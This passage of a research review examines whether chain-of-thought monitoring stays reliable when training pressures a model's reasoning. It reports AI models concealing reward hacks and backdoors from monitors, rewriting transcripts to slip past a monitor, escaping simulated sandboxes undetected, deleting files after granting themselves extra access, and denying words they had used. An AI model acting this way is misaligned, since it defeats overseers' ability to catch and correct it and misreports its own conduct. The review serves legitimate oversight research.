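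The researchers tested these predictions in two settings. In one, models inserted a backdoor, or hidden weakness, into code while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, models had to track a coin through a series of flips while the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin task, even a length penalty created a conflict, because the model had to shorten its working to abbreviations and a reader could no longer be sure what they meant.

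Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn from, apparently because models strongly tend to reason openly. This may explain why some experimenters who put pressure on a CoT found no obfuscation. They may have stopped before the pressure overcame this tendency.

The framework is less helpful when a developer doesn't know what the output reward favours. A penalty for reasoning about cheating does little harm in a task that offers no easy way to cheat. In the OpenAI experiment, the conflict arose because the agent could edit the tests. Developers can fix the loopholes they know about. The penalty is therefore most likely to teach the agent to hide its reasoning in tasks with unnoticed loopholes, where the developer also most needs the CoT.

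Developers have a commercial reason to penalise long reasoning, because shorter reasoning is cheaper. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, to reason more briefly. Another language model rated how fully and clearly each CoT accounted for the answer, from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These losses are modest compared with the collapse that OpenAI saw. But the scale measures how well the CoT explains ordinary answers, so we cannot tell from these scores whether a monitor would still catch misconduct.

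### Does concealment spread to new tasks?

Researchers trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to test whether a habit of concealment carries over to unseen tasks. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with extra information and told them to ignore that information, but the reward favoured answers that used it.

The researchers used four sets of questions. In the first, the model saw leaked scores from a grader that favoured wrong answers. In the second, the user stated a belief, and the reward favoured agreeing with it. In the third, the model had to choose between pieces of code and saw a few leaked test cases that the faulty code would pass. In the fourth, the morally corrupt option would benefit the user. The researchers trained each model on three of the sets, along with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the remaining set. They also tested it on questions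 that were never used in training, from users with dangerous medical beliefs.

In every run, a language model penalised any written admission of using the extra information. In some runs, that model read the CoT. The trained models then chose the rewarded answer almost every time on the training tasks, while a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on the unseen sets, including the medical questions.

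In other runs, the penalty applied only to the summary that the model wrote for the user after its CoT, which makes these runs the most directly relevant to written justifications. The CoT also stopped mentioning the extra information, even on unseen tasks, although it was not penalised directly. When asked about first aid for a burn, one model said in its CoT that it was unsure of the basics, then chose the essential oils that the user favoured instead of the correct treatment. Zhou and Tao cite this kind of result as evidence that supervising only a model's output can cause obfuscation across tasks.

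This complicates any policy that treats messages and the CoT separately. A company that grades its agents' justifications can also change their private reasoning, even if it believes it is leaving that reasoning alone, because the same weights produce both and the model writes its summary with the CoT in its context. A CoT that never mentions the extra information makes it easier to write a summary that doesn't mention it either.

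The obfuscated reasoning took several forms. Sometimes the model wrote as if it had misunderstood the question and guessed the rewarded answer. Sometimes it wrote about irrelevant matters, such as the question's grammar. In other cases the reasoning looked normal but still led to the rewarded answer. A monitor trained to recognise one of these forms could easily miss the others.

These experiments show that concealment can spread, but they don't measure how often it would. The researchers trained with four random seeds and published the clearest examples of spreading. When they rewrote the unseen questions to put the extra information in ordinary prose, the larger model's concealment still carried over to two of the four question sets, but not clearly to the other two. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the one on the CoT, so the experiments can't show which kind of penalty is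 more harmful. The models could use the extra information without reasoning about it, which made it easy to leave out.

### How much pressure does it take?

After discovering that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change them. Redwood Research, which reviewed this work, reports that various amounts of reinforcement learning were not enough to change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of the experiments, OpenAI graded more samples than it had accidentally graded for any released model.

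Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested, but points out that other properties may change at different speeds. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in one of every thousand CoTs, and the grader penalises only those CoTs. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. Its overall monitorability score would stay the same, but the developer would lose a rare and important warning.

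The reviewer's rough rule is that training pressure on the CoT grows in proportion to how much the CoT affects the reward. If the CoT accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, training on 10,000 attempts should change the CoT about as much as training on one attempt in which it accounts for all the variation. This follows from the mathematics of simple policy gradients with small updates, but it may not hold for methods such as GRPO, which can magnify small differences within a group of attempts.

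Even by this rule, a tiny proportion of a very large training run can be a lot of training. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, in which 1.5% were exposed to a grader that could see the CoT, and the CoT affected up to 1% of that grader's scores. Up to 1.5 billion tokens would then be under pressure. Judging by the settings Zhou and Tao report, each of their runs probably used at most a few million tokens, yet the models in three of the six penalised runs still learned to stall and cheat. The models and penalties are too different for a close comparison, but a low percentage is not enough to show that the pressure was harmless.

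Stronger pressure does not always lead to more concealment. Zhou and Tao used only a weak penalty for drifting away from the original model. They note that in earlier experiments with similar tasks and a detector that read the model's activations, honest behaviour appeared when the penalties for drift and detection were both high enough. The outcome depends on the combination of settings, so a developer cannot rely on one penalty strength being safe.

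### Would larger models behave in the same way?

OpenAI's 2025 experiment is the closest of these to commercial practice, because it used the same coding tasks that the company used to train its leading models. But the agent's hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them in the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues, who ran the experiment, expect complex hacks to be harder to hide, because the agent may need to work through them in writing. They also expect more capable models to need less written reasoning for the same task, so more of their hacks would be easy to hide.

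OpenAI tested whether models could control their reasoning on request and found that they were bad at it. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat better control, but more reasoning and more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, made it worse. OpenAI considered the poor control good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to shape it to evade a monitor. The test is only indirect evidence of what rewarding or penalising reasoning would do, since training can teach a model to do things it can't do on request.

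OpenAI's newer Astra model is much better at controlling its CoT than the company's earlier Sol model, and can do more without any CoT. If conflicting rewards are hard to learn from because a model reasons openly, Astra would probably learn from them more easily than the models in these experiments. The amount of pressure that older models withstood is therefore not a safe guide to how much current ones will withstand.

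Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained against a CoT monitor, choosing a version that often cheated and hid it. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. They then trained the model further without the monitor, rewarding reasoning that was more informative about its output. Detection rose to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to reason at similar length raised detection only to 3.9%, so longer reasoning alone did not explain the improvement. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, and the researchers could measure the miss rate only because they had kept some tests hidden from the model.

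## Does leaving reasoning out of the reward keep it informative?

An output-only reward removes the direct incentive to write persuasive reasoning. But the chain of thought (CoT) stays informative only if the model also writes down what drives its behaviour when it isn't rewarded for doing so. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tests whether models do this, using misspecified rewards, which favour something other than what the prompt asks for. Developers can't fully avoid such rewards, because nobody can check complex work perfectly.

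The researchers trained three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Nano, on three tasks:

- **Word limit.** The prompt set a maximum length, and the misspecified reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model divided a score between two answers that people had liked equally, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The misspecified reward was highest when Gemini's answer got 0.9 of the total.
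- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a program that passed every test. The misspecified reward paid only for programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

For each model and task, the researchers also trained a control model on a true reward that matched the prompt. Both versions saw the same prompts, and both rewards depended only on the output. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds.

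By the end of training, the models with misspecified rewards hacked in 87% of test cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The controls' 5% came entirely from coding, where a program with an ordinary bug can also pass some tests and fail others. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks.

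The monitor did not see the output, so the 18% measures only what the CoT revealed. A program that counts words would have caught every hack in the word-limit task, but what the CoT reveals matters most when a developer cannot easily check the output.

### Why the reasoning stayed on the stated task

In the word-limit task, some models wrote answers three times as long as the limit while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it, even though no grader had penalised them for admitting a plan to exceed it. Yan and Hewitt argue that this happens because a model reasons mostly about what is in its prompt, and can learn to earn the reward without changing how it reasons.

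The Price equation, under which a trait spreads only if it is correlated with reward, helps explain why. Suppose the model reasons about keeping to the word limit in every attempt but exceeds it in half of them. The long answers earn the reward, so training makes them more common. The reasoning about the limit appears in every attempt, so it is uncorrelated with the reward and stays as common as before, even as the model exceeds the limit more often.

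Reasoning can even help cause a hack without revealing it. Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from the hacking models to the original models, from before this training, and let the original models write the answers. In the word-limit task, the original models exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. The researchers had set each limit so that only about a tenth of the model's earlier answers were longer. Many of the borrowed CoTs listed a large number of topics to cover, which leads to a long answer but gives a monitor little reason for suspicion.

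In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which contained nothing the monitor could use. In others, it included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for the bug. A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence to find. Luna did better than the older GPT-4.1 mini on the word-limit and coding tasks, but not on judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

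This also happened when the reward did not contradict the prompt. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, two of the three models became harder to monitor. GPT-OSS-120B became easier to monitor because it listed even more topics and the monitor treated the long lists as a sign of a long answer.

These rewards were unusually perverse. The coding reward went only to faulty programs, whereas in ordinary training a reward with weak tests still goes to correct ones too. Developers therefore shouldn't expect their own monitors to miss 82% of hacks. But monitors can miss hacks in the same way whenever training rewards something that the prompt doesn't mention and that the model can do without reasoning about it.

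### Training a model to state what its reward favours

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy, reward description training, which doesn't require the developer to know in advance what the reward favours. During a first training run, the developer regularly saves the model's answers to 50 separate questions, along with their rewards. Another language model studies the answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer tries adding each description to an untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that most improves that model's reward. For Nemotron in the word-limit task, the chosen description was that exceeding the 1,351-word limit predicted a high reward.

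The developer then trains a fresh copy of the model. In half of the attempts at each question, the prompt includes the description, and the model tends to repeat it in its reasoning. The update treats these attempts as if the prompt had not included the description, so the model learns to mention what the reward favours without being prompted. The other half omit the description to provide a comparison. In early experiments that included it in every prompt, the model mentioned it in its reasoning in nearly every attempt, whether the reward was high or low, so the rewards did not reinforce mentioning it.

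The researchers used two scores to measure the result, both variants of g-mean squared. The hack-detection score measures how well the monitor separates hacks from other outputs:

hack detection = adjusted TPR × √(TNR in hacking model × TNR in control)

TPR and TNR are the monitor's true positive and true negative rates. The adjustment to the TPR allows for hacks that would have happened without the misspecified reward. For example, 67% of GPT-OSS-20B's programs counted as hacks under the misspecified reward, compared with 15% under the true one. The misspecified reward therefore accounts for 78% of its hacks, and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets full credit.

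The reward-detection score measures how well the monitor can identify which reward the developer used. The hack rates below are from before the remedy, and all figures are averages over the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Hack detection, before and after | Reward detection, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
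| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| Average | 5% | 87% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

Hack detection rose by 24 points out of 100 and reward detection by 42. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%. In the coding task, models wrote statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

The coding task shows why the two scores can differ so much. A model that sets out to write a faulty program sometimes writes one that fails every test. The misspecified reward gives no credit for such a program, so the researchers did not count it as a hack. A monitor that correctly noticed the model's aim therefore scored lower on hack detection but higher on reward detection.

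Other false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor. In the judging task, the true reward favoured equal scores, and one description of it included the phrase "regardless of response quality". Control models trained with such descriptions behaved as the researchers wanted, but the monitor flagged them more often.

The remedy also did little to stop the hacking. The retrained models still hacked in 79% of cases, and most of the decrease came from GPT-OSS-120B in the word-limit task. A developer who learned that the reward favoured faulty programs would do better to correct the reward than to train a model to state that it is exploiting it. The description may therefore be more useful than the second training run. If the developer can't correct the reward, a model that states its aim is at least easier to catch.

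### Text can be free of pressure and still leave out the cause

Researchers had already seen models omit what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint at the answer and looked at the cases in which a model used the hint. In many settings, the model acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, the models did not become more likely to mention the hints, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor.

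Those models are now old, and some later results are more encouraging. *A positive case for faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported early tests in which agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. The monitor caught GPT-5 over 50 percentage points more often when it could read the model's reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this may be because it had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and because monitors already caught the model very often without the summaries.

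The results differ partly because the tasks differ. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, because choosing the suggested answer takes no planning. A secret side task during a longer job probably takes several steps, and an agent that has to work them out in writing reveals them to the monitor. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. The protection comes from the misbehaviour being hard enough to require written reasoning, and rewarding only the output merely avoids weakening that protection.

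A report written after the agent has acted has no such protection, because the agent can be completely wrong about its reasons without having done the task any worse. If nobody scores these reports, training puts almost no pressure on them, but nothing makes them accurate either. An agent asked why it deleted a branch may simply give the kind of reason that usually follows such a question in its training data.

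In a podcast interview reported in the Chinese article *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who reads the raw reasoning of leading models, said that some models use words such as "illusions" and "marinade" in their CoT far more often than people do. If a user asks such a model why it kept using "illusions", he said, it replies, apparently sincerely, that it never used the word. An investigator would need a record of the CoT to see that this is false.

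Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and that their meaning is unclear the rest of the time. He attributes the odd vocabulary to the lack of any pressure on the CoT to use standard English. Rewarding only the output leaves the model free to be candid, but it also lets the model develop a shorthand that people can't follow. A grader that rewarded plain language might keep the text readable, but the CoT would then affect the reward.

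### Reasoning without written steps

Models need to reason in writing less than they used to. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from pre-release tests of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

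*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests a wider range of tasks. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. For Astra, that length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because the model scored near the top of the test's range. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

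This matters for monitoring because a skilled person can plan a good deal of misbehaviour in 40 minutes of thinking. A model may not be able to hide every plan of that size, though, because the tests posed self-contained problems, whereas an agent has to deal with unfamiliar systems and respond to what it finds.

Much of the change is unrelated to the reward. In their November study of OpenAI's models, Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. A base model is the version before reinforcement learning, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so they have little reason to avoid this side effect.

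Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture have a similar effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The loop lets a result from a late layer return to an early one without being written out as text, so there is less reason to expect hard reasoning to appear in the chain of thought.

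OpenAI's model card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, responded that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now". In March, OpenAI had repeated its commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of its leading models. If it kept that commitment with Astra, the decrease happened under the policy meant to protect the CoT.

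### Control over what the reasoning reveals

A model that still reasons in writing may be able to choose what to leave out. Researchers measure this ability as chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about its own CoT, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models tested on more than 13,000 tasks. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

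In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, reinforcement learning cut the score by more than a factor of ten. This supported the view that reasoning stays hard to manipulate if developers don't reward it directly.

Later results have weakened that reassurance. In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned open models on reasoning that followed one set of instructions, and the models became meaningfully better at following instructions in OpenAI's separate test. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, so the March result may have depended on the particular model and training tasks. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, has stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model. A developer can therefore release a model with this ability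 without knowing it.

The AISI found in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, although they still struggled to do so across tens of thousands of words. An agent may therefore reveal something on a long task that it could have left out on a short one. But the models in these tests were following explicit instructions, and the AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in normal use. The ability to conceal becomes dangerous when a model also has a reason to use it, and penalizing bad reasoning can create one. The case for excluding the CoT from the reward therefore gets stronger as models get better at controlling their reasoning, even though exclusion can't stop that ability from growing.

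As the CoT becomes less useful, monitors have to rely more on actions, but monitoring actions is also becoming harder. The AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

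The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's test sessions, so the undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all sessions. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex operations. These results show that developers can't assume an agent's action logs will make up for a less informative CoT, but they don't show how often a released model would escape.

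### Habits that come from earlier models

A developer can exclude the CoT from its own reward and still train on text that an earlier reward shaped. Many developers use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the output of another model (the teacher). The standard method copies the teacher's reasoning along with its actions. If training against a grader made the teacher's reasoning look innocent, the student can learn to do the same by imitation, even without a reward.

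*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) tested something close to this. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to prefer gambles, and it sometimes made up justifications for choosing them. One group of student models learned from its reasoning and answers, and a comparison group learned from the original model. The first group began to rationalise too. Even students trained only on dilemmas in which either choice was allowed learned to justify breaking a rule, though they had never seen the teacher break one. The effect appeared in students from three model families.

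Developers can try removing bad examples from the teacher's text, but this often fails. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired through imitation, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples carried the traits. They did not study concealment in reasoning, but that would be even harder to filter out, because successful concealment looks like ordinary reasoning.

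Wang and colleagues list model-generated training data, alongside reinforcement learning, as something that may help models control their reasoning. A promise to exclude the CoT from the reward is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the models that generated the training data.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on a teacher's actions and left the space for its reasoning empty. They also limited how far the students could drift from their original behaviour. When the students later reasoned in writing, they kept their own style but acted more like the teacher. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the success rate of a small Qwen model rose from 7% to 18%.

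Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. A developer that uses none of the teacher's explanations therefore loses a good deal of performance. But the summaries bring back some of the risk, because the student again learns from text that describes the teacher's reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues measured task success rather than monitorability, so it remains unclear how candid the students' reasoning was.

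### How much does exclusion protect?

In a small Google training run, a model's reasoning became less informative about reward hacking when the reward process could see it. According to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

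This agrees with OpenAI's earlier *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of the models it studied. So without direct pressure on its reasoning, a model that mentions its hacks tends to keep mentioning them. The hacking models in Yan and Hewitt's experiment mostly didn't mention their hacks to begin with, so leaving their reasoning out of the reward could preserve much less.

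Suppose an agent hacks in 10% of its sessions, and a monitor catches every hack the CoT mentions and never raises a false alarm. If the CoT doesn't mention 11.2% of hacks, as at the start of Google's run, the chance that the agent hacked in a session with no alarm is 1.2%. If it doesn't mention 36.4%, as after training with visible thoughts, the chance is 3.9%. If the monitor instead misses 82% of hacks, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the chance is 8.4%, so someone reading the record learns very little from the absence of an alarm.

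Exclusion therefore helps expose misbehaviour that the model would otherwise discuss, but does almost nothing to expose misbehaviour that it can carry out without discussing. An admission in the CoT is good evidence in both cases, because the agent gained nothing by writing it. To learn how far they can trust a CoT that shows no misbehaviour, developers have to test the model on tasks where they can detect misbehaviour by other means. They have to repeat the test for each new model, because a model that can do more without written steps may produce a clean CoT more often, whether or not it has misbehaved.

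## Have AI developers managed to keep reasoning out of the reward?

AI developers have only partly managed to keep reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they avoid training their models' chains of thought (CoTs), but both disclosed in 2026 that software had let graders read some CoTs. Nobody has shown that this clearly damaged the affected models, but the evidence can't rule out that a model learned to leave out a rare and important admission.

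### What the companies say they do

In March 2025, OpenAI advised developers against strong pressure on the CoT, with the stated aim of "leaving CoTs unrestricted for monitoring" (quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*). OpenAI has since come to depend on that monitoring. Wang and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its written arguments that its work is safe enough. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring, starting with probes that read a model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. One section covers how to monitor agents without encouraging them to obfuscate.

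Anthropic (2025) stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its tests, that it had continued its practice of not training on the CoT. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against monitoring that reads CoTs or activations, with two exceptions. The first was a technical error in the reward. The second arose because Anthropic trained Mythos partly to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected those transcripts could read the CoT.

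A filter gives no reward, but it still determines which reasoning the new model learns from. Anthropic also acknowledges that the earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Models trained under different rules could therefore have passed on to Mythos a tendency to leave things out of its reasoning.

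Anthropic also tries to keep its monitors out of training while still acting on what they find. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a simple, separate test that recreates it, then train on data from a third source. For example, early internal users saw Mythos give itself more access than it should have and cause damage by deleting things. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. They rewarded the model only for avoiding it, not for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain by doing the same thing more discreetly.

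Google DeepMind researchers signed the appeal by Korbak and colleagues only as individuals, so it doesn't commit the company. In the comparison from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, Google measured the downside of exposing the CoT, but outsiders can't tell from those two small runs how it trains the models it releases.

### Open-weight developers

Some developers that publish their models' weights have disclosed that they deliberately rewarded or penalised the CoT. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by rewarding it for reasoning in a consistent language, among other things. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used one model to score R1's helpfulness from its answers alone and another to score its harmlessness from both its answers and its reasoning.

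MiniMax went further with its M1 model, training the chain of thought heavily against a reward model that turned out to give longer text higher scores. M1 learned to raise its score by writing longer reasoning, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during training.

Other developers shaped the reasoning less directly. Moonshot penalised length so strongly when training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning was at most a paragraph long. Alibaba's Qwen team prepared example chains of thought for Qwen3 to imitate, and removed those that showed guesswork or contradicted the final answer. This probably improved the examples, but it may also have taught the model that its reasoning should not look like guesswork, which would be unhelpful when it is guessing.

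The developers' published accounts of several models, including GLM-4.5 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, don't make clear whether the reward models saw the CoT. These models all date from 2025, and their developers may train current models differently. But the developers still have a reason to make reasoning presentable, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw CoT.

### The incidents at Anthropic

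The technical error in Mythos's training exposed chains of thought to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). That code sometimes included preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating software through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through the training of more than one model.

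Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. An earlier, separate error exposed some of Opus 4.6's CoTs to oversight in training, as Anthropic reported in that model's system card. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, where they could have had more influence on the finished model. Claude Opus 4's CoTs were also exposed to oversight in training, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

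Redwood Research's main criticism concerns the second error. It argues that after finding one leak in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that no other leak could go unnoticed. Anthropic itself says that the errors it found while developing Mythos, which also involved monitoring, evaluation and security, reflect a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

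In its defence, Anthropic relies on the CoT less than OpenAI does. In its risk update, it expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning is complete and accurate, and Redwood Research accepts that protecting the CoT was not among the company's top priorities. But Anthropic's other safeguards depend on similar promises about what stays out of the reward. In one test, it had Mythos rewrite transcripts of reward hacking to get them past the monitor used in training. With a single attempt, Mythos never got a hack below the threshold for a severe alert. When it could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against that monitor. That is reasonable, provided the monitor's verdicts never reach the reward by accident.

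### Did the error change how the models reason?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect, but thinks it's plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Two of its tests are relevant to this question.

In the first test, researchers replaced Mythos's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its exact wording held no hidden useful information. This is evidence against a secret code, but a model that left something out of its reasoning would also pass the test.

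The second test, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent a secret side task to complete without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long CoTs, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its CoT contains. The error might have contributed, but Mythos is also much more capable than its predecessors. To separate the two possible causes, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the error.

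A commenter on Redwood Research's post wondered whether the models' control over their CoTs differs between software engineering and the three affected kinds of task. Checking this would take much less compute than retraining. A difference would suggest that the exposure mattered, but finding none would prove little, because a model that learns to conceal its reasoning on one kind of task can do the same on others.

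The affected models still wrote some very unguarded reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reproduces the model's work on a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24. The training data wrongly listed the answer as 48, so the model had been rewarded for giving that answer. Opus 4.6 kept working out 24 and writing 48, and eventually wrote that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with a wrong answer in the training data, so the outbursts could help staff find faulty rewards. A grader that penalised the outbursts for sounding unprofessional might have removed that clue without correcting the reward.

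The example shows that the exposure didn't make all of the reasoning bland, but it doesn't show whether the model is equally open about misconduct, which a grader would have more reason to mark down.

### What OpenAI disclosed

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' CoTs free of such pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when training exposes CoTs to graders, and had used it to scan past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts.

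OpenAI showed a draft of its post to Redwood Research, which published a review. OpenAI argued that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm, and gave two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI first compared scores from graders that could read the chain of thought (CoT) with scores from graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that could not read the CoT but had slightly different prompts. So reading the CoT had no easily measured effect on the reward.

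The second concerned the trained models. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected.

Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a large and obvious effect, which had been a real possibility. But both measurements could miss small effects. For example, if two graders with slightly different prompts disagree in 3% of cases, the comparison can't detect a CoT that changes the score in only 1%.

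The monitorability score might not detect that a model had stopped making rare admissions, such as admitting a goal of gaining power. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such concerning statements. OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra worry the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

Even if the unlikely case were true, a monitor might still catch the model when the model had to write out a harmful plan. But the monitor could miss harmful acts that need no written plan, and later models trained on this model's output could have the same problem.

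The review also shows how much outsiders must take on trust. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. But it treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, and that scale determines how large the cumulative effect of a weak pressure could be. OpenAI staff also told the reviewer that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but could not share why. According to Redwood Research, a reader who assumes that OpenAI would report selectively has no reason to be convinced by the post.

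The reviewer suggests that OpenAI publish the average difference between the rewards given by graders that can read the CoT and graders that can't, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. This would measure how much the reward depends on the CoT, whereas an agreement rate only measures how often the two verdicts match.

### Are accidental leaks the main problem?

Redwood Research warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing training on the chain of thought. The 1.5% exposure at OpenAI may well have mattered less than the company's deliberate practices of rewarding final answers and sometimes training models to imitate the output of earlier ones.

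Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar guess about Anthropic. He thinks Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training in effect puts pressure on the CoT. But he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer, and sometimes think in the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the private reasoning. If he is right, much of the pressure would remain even if Anthropic prevented every accident.

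This is a good argument against treating a leak-free reward as proof that a CoT is trustworthy, but a much weaker one against looking for leaks, since looking takes little effort compared with changing how a company trains its models.

### Two ways to test for a leak

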